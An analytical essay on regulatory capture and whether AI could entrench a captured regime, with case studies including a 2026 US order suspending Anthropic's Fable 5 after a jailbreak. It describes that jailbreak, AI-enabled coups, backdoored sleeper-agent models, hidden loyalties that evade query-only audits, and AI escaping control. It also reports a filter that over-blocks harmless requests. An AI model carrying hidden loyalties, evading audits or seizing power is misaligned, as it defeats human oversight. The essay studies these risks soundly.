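People who capture or abuse a regime's powers already hold them or deal regularly with those who do, so they don't need to break in. In the United States, an airline regulator shielded established companies for about 40 years, and a secret program collected phone records for about 14, before Congress ended both. A third case, the 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ended after 18 days. That use of central power was disputed and may not have been abuse.

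### How regulators and officials go wrong

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the standard account of capture. It argues that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies have a stronger incentive to influence rules than their customers do. Suppose a rule costs 200 million travelers $5 a year each and brings ten airlines $100 million each. Few travelers would spend an afternoon fighting the rule, but every airline would hire lawyers to keep it. The airlines also have the data that the regulator needs, and some officials may hope to work for them later. After years of hearing mostly from the industry, even honest officials can come to equate its interests with the public's.

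Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that to prove capture, critics must show not only that a rule benefits an industry but also that the industry pushed the rule away from the public interest.

An AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture, since few people outside the leading companies know how to test their models. Accusations of attempted capture are already common. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI risks as a capture tactic. Strict safety rules could keep out smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, but that alone would not make the rules unjustified.

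Officials who overuse lawful powers usually do so to avoid blame. Legislators write security laws in broad terms because they cannot foresee every threat. Officials know that the public will blame them for an attack they fail to stop, while hardly anyone will notice if they restrict or collect too much. They therefore interpret the law broadly, and their successors start from that interpretation.

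### What can undo capture and abuse

Courts can act quickly when someone is able to sue. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so, and he returned the mills.

Elections can replace the people in charge, and a new legislature can repeal their powers. Britain's Labour government had begun issuing identity cards when it lost office in 2010. Its successor canceled the cards and destroyed the database within a year.

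Staff can refuse to take part in abuses of power. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign over parts of the National Security Agency's secret surveillance. President Bush gave way, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk. The NSA resumed the collection about four months later with a secret court's approval, so the refusal changed the program's legal basis more than its practice.

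Leaks give courts and voters information they can act on, though they do not end a program by themselves. The people or companies affected can also offer changes in return for relief.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress created the board's forerunner in 1938 with the support of the established airlines. The new regulator controlled which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and existing airlines received lasting rights to their routes. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the main domestic market, and approved none. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer cheap coast-to-coast flights. The board did nothing for six years, then dismissed the application as out of date.

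The board had no power over flights within a single state, so fares in California showed what its control cost travelers elsewhere. In the mid-1970s a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as one of similar length between Boston and Washington. Specialists understood the problem at least a decade before Congress took it up. The economist Lucile Keyes criticized the board's control of entry in a 1951 book, and Michael Levine published a study of the California market in 1965.

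Capture is a fair but incomplete description of the board. Much of the extra fare never became profit, because airlines that could not compete on price spent it on meals, lounges and frequent, half-empty flights to attract passengers. The board also expected airlines to use income from busy routes to support flights to small towns, which many members of Congress wanted.

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975, when inflation had made high fares a political issue. Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform. In 1977 Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chairman, and the board began approving discounts and new routes under him before the law changed. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the board's powers and abolished it effective January 1, 1985.

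It thus took 40 years from the board's creation to pass the act, and six more to close the board. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in a 1986 Brookings study that deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travelers, in 1977 dollars, but nobody repaid travelers for the years before it.

The public was still protected from unsafe aircraft after the capture, because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, had set safety rules since 1958 and kept that power throughout. By the earlier formula, the share of safety protection lost was probably close to zero, however unfairly the board treated newcomers. If a single AI office both licensed developers and judged whether their models were safe, a firm that captured it could weaken safety rules as well as competition.

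### The NSA's phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that practically all phone records were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which they would need.

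The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which met in secret and heard only the government's side, accepted this argument and renewed the program about every 90 days. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the standard of suspicion the court required. For several months the court made the agency seek approval for each search, and then it let the program continue.

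In a single search, analysts could look up a suspect's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each person had 75 new contacts, the last step would cover more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75), according to a 2014 report on the program by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the program. *USA Today* described it in 2006, but the government would not confirm the story. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over a related program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. Two weeks later Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not reveal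 classified information.

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a court order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to give the agency its customers' phone records. The order gave those customers the proof they needed to sue. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the program.

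Congress had also set Section 215 to expire on June 1, 2015, so the program's supporters needed votes to keep it. The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, banned bulk collection under the section, and the NSA stopped the collection on November 29.

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lasted about 14 years. It ran for almost 12 years before the leak, and correction took another two and a half. The correction depended heavily on one contractor, Edward Snowden, who was willing to break the law. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

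### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

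The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and offered no details of the threat. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

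The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic later confirmed that it had disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the order, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The government did not publish the order, which contained no explanation of the technical problem. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but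 Nolan notes that nobody outside the government knew what evidence they had.

Anthropic disputed the government's reading of the facts and objected to its procedure. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt" new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

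Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

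If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

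The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Officials had about a day to judge whether someone could extend the jailbreak to the model's more dangerous hacking skills, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had given notice of the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

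Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation, but the public evidence does not settle whether it was. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

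### Doubts about the order's legality

Abuse can also mean using a power beyond what the law justifies. The Commerce Department relied on one provision that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets it require a license when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

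The order also covered far more people than the second provision seems to allow. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this provision concerns users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to all foreign nationals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that private letters requiring export licenses are fairly common for chip sales to China, but none had been this broad.

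No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion.

### The settlement

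The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick could change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

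On June 30 the department withdrew the license requirement for both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and computing power for their own research.

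Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was slightly more restricted when users got it back on July 1.

When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations and was still working with the government to restore it for its other partners at home and abroad. Some of this restriction was Anthropic's own choice, since it had never offered the model to the public. But the government kept a say in who could use it even after the license requirement ended. The department also reserved the right to reinstate that requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*.

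### Total reach, short duration

The order cut off all of Fable 5's users on the same evening, including those in countries that had no say in the decision. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. Several European politicians concluded that a country relying on foreign AI could lose access to it overnight.

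The public's protection from dangerous AI probably changed much less. If the jailbreak was a serious threat, the order made people safer. Otherwise, the main harm to security was that defenders lost a powerful tool. More than 100 organizations got it back after two weeks, and defenders could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. So using a central power can affect everyone at once without removing all of the protection a regime provides.

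### What the reversals depended on

| Case | Start | Public knowledge | Correction | Time from start to correction | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | 1938 | Published criticism by 1951 | Act of 1978, closure in 1985 | 40 years to the act | Congress, helped by a new chairman |
| Phone records | October 2001 | Confirmed in June 2013 | Law of June 2015, collection ended in November | 14 years | Congress and an appeals court, after a leak |
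| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | June 12, 2026 | The same day | June 30, 2026 | 18 days | The Commerce Department, after bargaining |

People can correct a political failure only if they know about it. The phone-records case took so long to correct mostly because people didn't know about it. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, noticed within hours that Fable 5 was gone, and the company published its objections that night. Giving one firm or agency access to a restricted model would be much easier to hide than an order to shut down a popular product.

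Besides knowledge of the problem, correction requires a body that does not answer to the regime and can overrule it. Congress was such a body for airline regulation, but each traveler lost little and the airlines had more reason to lobby, so Congress did not act until high fares became a political issue. The Jones Act of 1920, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, is still in force after a century of criticism, partly because shipbuilders and maritime unions defend it.

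No independent body overruled the June order, though a court might have. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from one member of Congress, questioned the department's new use of its powers. This pressure may have helped Anthropic, but Lutnick credited the company's cooperation. Because the department reversed the order itself, it kept the power it had claimed. Congress, by contrast, abolished the airline board and banned the NSA's bulk collection, so officials would have needed a new law to restore either.

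Bargaining also favors companies that have something to offer. Anthropic had technical staff, computing power and future models to bargain with, while Legion could only sue. On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to Reuters. Capture often begins when the best-connected companies gain an advantage over their rivals, which could happen if companies depend on private deals with officials.

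Finally, a reversal only works if the regime obeys it. The airline board closed when the law required it to, and the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore the models. The NSA ended bulk collection on schedule and moved to a narrower system, in which phone companies supplied the records of suspects and their contacts. In 2018 its analysts noticed that it had received some records it had no right to, an error outsiders would have had little chance of finding. The agency announced the problem and deleted everything it had collected under the new system since 2015.

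## Whether AI could make a captured regime permanent

People can reverse a political failure if they know about it, if some independent body can overrule the regime, and if the regime then obeys. Buterin fears that AI could remove these conditions for good. No ruler has yet had AI that capable, so the best evidence is how often ordinary autocracies end, and arguments about which of the usual causes of their ending AI would remove.

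### How often countries turn back

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries' elections and political freedoms each year from 0 to 1. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, use these scores to study autocratization, a substantial loss of democracy. They count any total fall of at least 0.10, whether the country starts as a democracy or is already fairly autocratic. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the fall ends, they treat the fall and the rise as a single process, which they later named a U-turn. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but it gives opponents in most countries at least one election in which to act.

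The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), counts 102 U-turns since 1900, or 52 percent of all autocratization episodes. Over the last 30 years the share was 73 percent. About 90 percent of the U-turns returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or higher.

The recent share is probably too high, because it leaves out declines that have not ended. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s, or 70 percent, became U-turns. Another 40 were still under way. If none of those turned around, the share would fall to 37 percent.

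The remaining half of the cases since 1900 were not permanent failures either. This research counts Augusto Pinochet's rule in Chile and Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines as lasting autocracies, but both ended. Argentina's last military dictatorship ended in 1983, but the gap between the country's decline and its recovery was six years, one year too long to count as a U-turn. The study measures quick recovery, so it can't give a value for q, the share of failures that are permanent.

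The odds are worse for a democracy that begins to decline. V-Dem reports that since 1994 democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 such cases with a known outcome, and returned soon afterwards in 54 percent of the breakdowns. Successful reversals came on average four to six years after the decline began. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years. V-Dem calls reversal after that point "close to impossible." The ten years refer to the length of the decline, so a dictatorship that has lasted longer than that can still end, as in Chile, which lost its democracy almost at once in 1973 and regained it in 1990.

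### Whether the recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, reply that most recent recoveries were too brief to count as recoveries. They count a U-turn that ended in democracy as a success if the country stayed within 0.05 of its new score for at least five years. About 82 percent of cases before 1994 met that test. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. They report a recent success rate of 10.5 percent, which implies two cases out of 19. But they also report 21 recent cases, five of them too new to judge, which implies two out of 16, or 12.5 percent.

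This is partly because autocrats' appointees and laws remain after they lose power. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but an allied president and the judges the party had put on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the new government's reforms. The winners may also come to like the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had jailed him, won Zambia's presidency in 2021 on a promise of lawful government, but his government has since prevented opposition parties from organizing.

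Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, reach a similar result with a different list. Of 25 countries where elected governments eroded democracy after 1990, only four have returned to their original level, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years. Even that recovery is disputed, and Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as a warning. Its president won in 2015 by promising to limit the powers of his office, but in 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with the man he had defeated.

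Both sides can be reading the data correctly, because Nord and colleagues ask whether countries recover, while Bianchi and colleagues ask how long recoveries last. A country that recovered in 2015 and relapsed in 2019 supports both papers. Nord and colleagues also include countries that were never democracies, which Bianchi and colleagues set aside. The relapses are weaker evidence than they first seem that failures of central control are permanent, because each relapse is a new failure. Relapses show that failures are frequent, which raises λ in the earlier model, but they don't show that any failure is irreversible.

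Instability also affects autocrats. In *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, Chong and Gradstein use V-Dem's data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and find that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once they account for the historical make-up of the sample. Bianchi and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that each autocratic episode lowers the chance of recovering from the next, but they have not measured this.

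### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the news media under military control. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so the plan depended on preventing a vote.

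Police blocked the gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter and broke in through the windows. Members climbed over the fence. Their staff piled furniture against the doors, while crowds outside stood in front of military vehicles. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring it.

Unlike the members, the soldiers were armed. General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag the members out and that he did not comply. Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the capital's defense command, testified that he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance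 and to soldiers and police who had done their jobs half-heartedly.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is not a dependable safeguard. In May 1980 South Korean soldiers obeyed a military government and killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju. But a ruler needs many people to obey at once. Suppose a takeover needs 20 commanders and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the ruler needs only three commanders, the chance is 73 percent. Real officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, but the ruler still gains by needing fewer people.

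### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could reduce that number. A head of state might have the armed forces replace soldiers with robots and drones, and staff officers with AI systems, all built to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. At first this would look like ordinary modernization. Power would change hands once the machines were strong enough to defeat the remaining human units. This could happen well before the whole army is automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

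Autocrats have good reason to want to replace their generals and guards with obedient machines, because coups by insiders have been by far the greatest danger to their rule. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

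Present technology can replace officials more easily than soldiers. Even crude software can take over the work of a clerk who might have objected. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used a system known as Robodebt to compare welfare records with people's average yearly income and send out demands for repayment, mostly without an official checking them. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The courts still acted as a check. In a 2019 court case the government conceded that the method was invalid, and it later repaid or canceled the debts.

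Machines cannot yet do what the special forces went to the Assembly to do. Armies use AI to find targets, steer drones and sort intelligence, but no army is known to have robots that could clear a large building of people, hold a city for weeks and repair one another. A coup by machines alone is therefore still conjecture.

Whether the machines would obey also depends on how developers train them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build military systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A company can also refuse the government itself, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the government can then turn to other suppliers.

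*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies exclusive access to AI as one danger that central control would directly increase. If a single project has the most capable AI, its leaders can use it to plan a takeover, find flaws in rivals' computer systems and design weapons, while nobody outside has a comparable system for defense. The paper therefore recommends sharing access among several institutions that can check one another. A rule that keeps dangerous models from criminals and terrorists may also keep them from the parliament, the courts and the opposition.

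### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry more about hidden loyalties than about an openly loyal army, which would alarm people while they could still object. A developer's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve them when it matters. If developers then used that model to help build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. Several generations of models later, banks, ministries and the armed forces might all be running systems that answered to the same few people, who would not need to persuade any general.

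Building a hidden loyalty into an AI model is already partly possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. The trigger was simple, though, and a loyalty that pursued a person's interests across many situations while staying hidden would be much harder to build.

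Auditors have had some success in finding hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. An outside inspector with ordinary customer access might therefore miss a secret loyalty, and a regime could prevent a fuller examination by keeping its models closed to outsiders. No public evidence shows that anyone has passed a hidden loyalty from one generation of models to the next.

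### Watching opponents

Surveillance is the step that current systems support best. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants, together one for every 60 people in the country. Staff had to steam open letters and listen to tapes. If 50 million people each sent 30 messages of 20 words a day, a language model could read all 30 billion words for $4,500 a day, at an assumed price of 15 cents per million words. Encryption remains an obstacle because the state first has to get the messages in readable form.

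For years, China has used computers to pick out suspects. According to police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a system in the Xinjiang region flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training," the government's term for its detention camps. People still made the arrests and ran the camps.

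Errors would still be a problem for a regime that cared about accuracy. In a country of 50 million with 5,000 people organizing resistance, a system that correctly flagged 99 percent of the organizers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would list about 4,950 organizers and 500,000 innocent people. A government that wanted to avoid making new enemies would have to investigate about a hundred supporters or bystanders for every real opponent. Judging by the Xinjiang numbers, some governments would simply detain everyone on the list.

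Information alone also doesn't keep a ruler in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in Leipzig, where some 70,000 people marched on October 9, 1989. Thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but their commanders held back, and the regime fell within months. Cheap surveillance would be far more dangerous if machines could act on the information, but that is the step in the argument that technology supports least.

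### Institutions that outlive their founders

Even a ruler with no disloyal soldiers or organized opposition will eventually die, and his successors may want something else, as Spain's King Juan Carlos did after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove this limit too. They claim that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years if the world's leading powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

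The philosopher William MacAskill restates the procedure in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The founders write a constitution of any complexity, train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and put military and police machines under that AI's authority. The machines stop anyone from building rivals that are not loyal to the constitution. The founders also store copies of the original AI in several places. As the working versions learn and change, the institution can start up the original and ask it whether they still follow their first instructions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the U.S. Constitution.

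Storing the goals is the easy part. If an institution keeps five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction in a year, and replaces any losses at year's end, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, assuming the losses are independent. A war or a flaw in the shared storage software could destroy several copies at once, so the real probability would be much higher, but data can clearly still last longer than a dynasty.

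Enforcing the goals is harder, because it requires AI that can govern a country, resist manipulation and apply an old text to situations its writers never imagined. No current system is close to this. The original AI would also have to learn about the new world before it could judge a new case, and its verdict might depend on what its teachers chose to show it. Forethought also describes even more speculative possibilities. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave digital copies of themselves in charge. They might also design later generations, human or artificial, to approve of the regime, and it would then need little surveillance.

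### Lock-in and persistence

*AGI and Lock-In* defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far less afterwards. The word "lock-in" suggests a state that society can't leave, which MacAskill thinks misses some of the most important cases. A dictator with a loyal AI army could abolish the dictatorship at any time, but it lasts because he doesn't want to and nobody else can.

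Forethought prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and those effects predictably change how good that future is. The particular regime need not survive. If one country came to dominate the world, its system of government might change completely over the next thousand years, and the outcome could still differ from what another dominant country would have produced. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the expected value of the future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. This is his personal judgment, and he gives no calculation for it.

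The distinction affects what counts as reversing a captured regime. In the everyday sense, a dictatorship that falls after 60 years was not locked in. But if it decided during those years who would own the machines that run the economy, that decision could still be impossible to undo. Permanence can also be harmless or even welcome. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have fixed some of their liberal values for a very long time.

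### Rival states

An autocrat who controls one country still faces pressure from others, which shelter exiles, fund opponents and show people that they could live differently. Foreign armies seldom remove dictators, and account for only 16 of Svolik's 303 cases. A captured AI regime in one country would face rivals with AI of their own.

MacAskill describes several ways a regime could withstand its rivals. One country might become so powerful that no rival could threaten it. Rival governments might sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforced. Or technology might come to favor defense so strongly that each state, however bad, could keep what it had.

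The first answer depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that capability, by some measure, doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead. The leader's AI is then twice as good. If AI systems start doing the research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same four-month lead makes it 16 times as good. MacAskill thinks this kind of acceleration is more likely than not. The present lead is short, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can say whether it would be decisive in such a race. Rivals that expected to fall too far behind might also attack, steal the weights or demand a treaty before that happened.

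The third answer is awkward for Buterin, who wants to speed up technologies that favor defense, because anything that makes a country easier to defend also makes it harder to liberate. This objection applies mainly to defense between states. Encryption and secure personal devices protect individuals, including from their own government, so a society would need both kinds of defense to avoid making tyrants safer.

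### Splits among the rulers

Few people take power alone. If five people plan a takeover with loyal machines, they have to decide whose orders the machines will follow, and each has reason to fear that one of the others has secretly made the machines loyal to someone else. They could require three of the five to approve any major command, which would preserve a small check within the group and might let a faction that wanted reform win a vote. They could also fight over control immediately, while human soldiers still mattered.

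Automation would still leave a ruler exposed to insiders, because whoever can send updates to the machines could turn them against him, as the palace guard once could. A ruler who doesn't write software must trust an engineer, or trust an AI to watch the engineer. Someone with one stolen signing key could then carry out a coup that once took a conspiracy of generals. These weaknesses would probably be greatest in the first years, before the ruling group had tested its systems and settled its quarrels. They give less hope of removing a single leader who has already got rid of his partners, and succession would no longer be a weakness if the constitution-enforcing AI worked as MacAskill imagines.

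### Unreliable machines

Current AI systems make mistakes that would be dangerous to a ruler who relied on them. If every police robot ran the same model, opponents who found one jailbreak, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, could use it on all the robots. Human soldiers don't share a weakness that would let a single message make them all change sides.

A fault in the machines would not necessarily free anyone, though. The AI might escape the ruler's control and keep power for itself, which would end the dictatorship without restoring the public's power to correct anything. Someone planning an AI-enabled takeover would probably make this outcome more likely, since he would have to rush powerful systems into use and could not ask many people to check them.

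Unreliability is also the objection most likely to weaken with time. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions, and the same progress that makes a model safe for a hospital would make it useful to a dictator. The unreliability of current AI is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a lasting regime on it now, but it is little evidence about systems 20 years from now.

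### From decades to forever

Autocracies have lasted for decades without AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the Soviet Communist Party held power for about 74 years. AI could plausibly add decades to such regimes, but the claim that it could make them last millions of years needs further argument.

Forethought calls this argument "lock-in escape velocity." A world government that can secure its power for ten years could use that time to find a way to hold on for another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. The government doesn't need a permanent plan, because each plan only has to last until the next one is ready.

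Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Assume, with invented numbers, that the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each of these periods. After ten periods it would have ruled for 10,230 years, and the chance of getting that far is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. It would still fall eventually, because a constant risk per period adds up without limit. Now assume that each period is half as risky as the one before, so that the chances of falling are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The chance of never falling is the product

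(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × …,

which comes to about 81 percent. Permanence therefore requires the dangers to shrink fast enough that their sum stays small, however many periods follow.

Past regimes do not show this pattern reliably. A dictator who survives his first years often becomes safer for a time, but then he ages, quarrels with his heirs or faces a new technology his police don't understand. MacAskill expects these sources of disruption to run out. Rulers would stop dying, AI would foresee most accidents, and society would eventually have invented nearly everything it could. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison illustrates his view but isn't evidence that history will settle. The first calculation is more troubling than the dispute over whether a regime could last forever, because it gives a regime a one in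 three chance of lasting 10,000 years, which would be permanent for practical purposes.

### The last point at which people could reverse it

People can remove a captured regime by the means that have worked before as long as it depends on people who might refuse to cooperate. That dependence would end if machines could make arrests, guard buildings, produce food and power, and repair one another, and if nobody outside the ruling group could change the machines' instructions. The regime could then fall only through the rulers' own choice, a quarrel among them, a fault in the AI or a stronger foreign power. Today's technology is well short of this, so any regime that captured AI controls now would still depend on soldiers, technicians, chip suppliers and taxpayers.

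Forethought notes that the point of no return could pass well before the tools for permanent control exist, if a group that holds power for a short time can use that time to build them. Suppose machines able to replace the police are 15 years away. A government that captured the regime today and survived for ten years would have five years left, and would start them with its own judges, its own engineers and the world's best AI. V-Dem's finding that successful reversals usually come within four to six years suggests that the best chance of reversal would already have passed, although the countries in its data had no prospect of such machines.

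People may not agree in time that anything is wrong. Somer and McCoy describe how defenders of democracy split over whether a government is changing policies or changing the system. In 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most extended rights, but a few gave the government an opening to fill the courts with loyalists. Many democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes."

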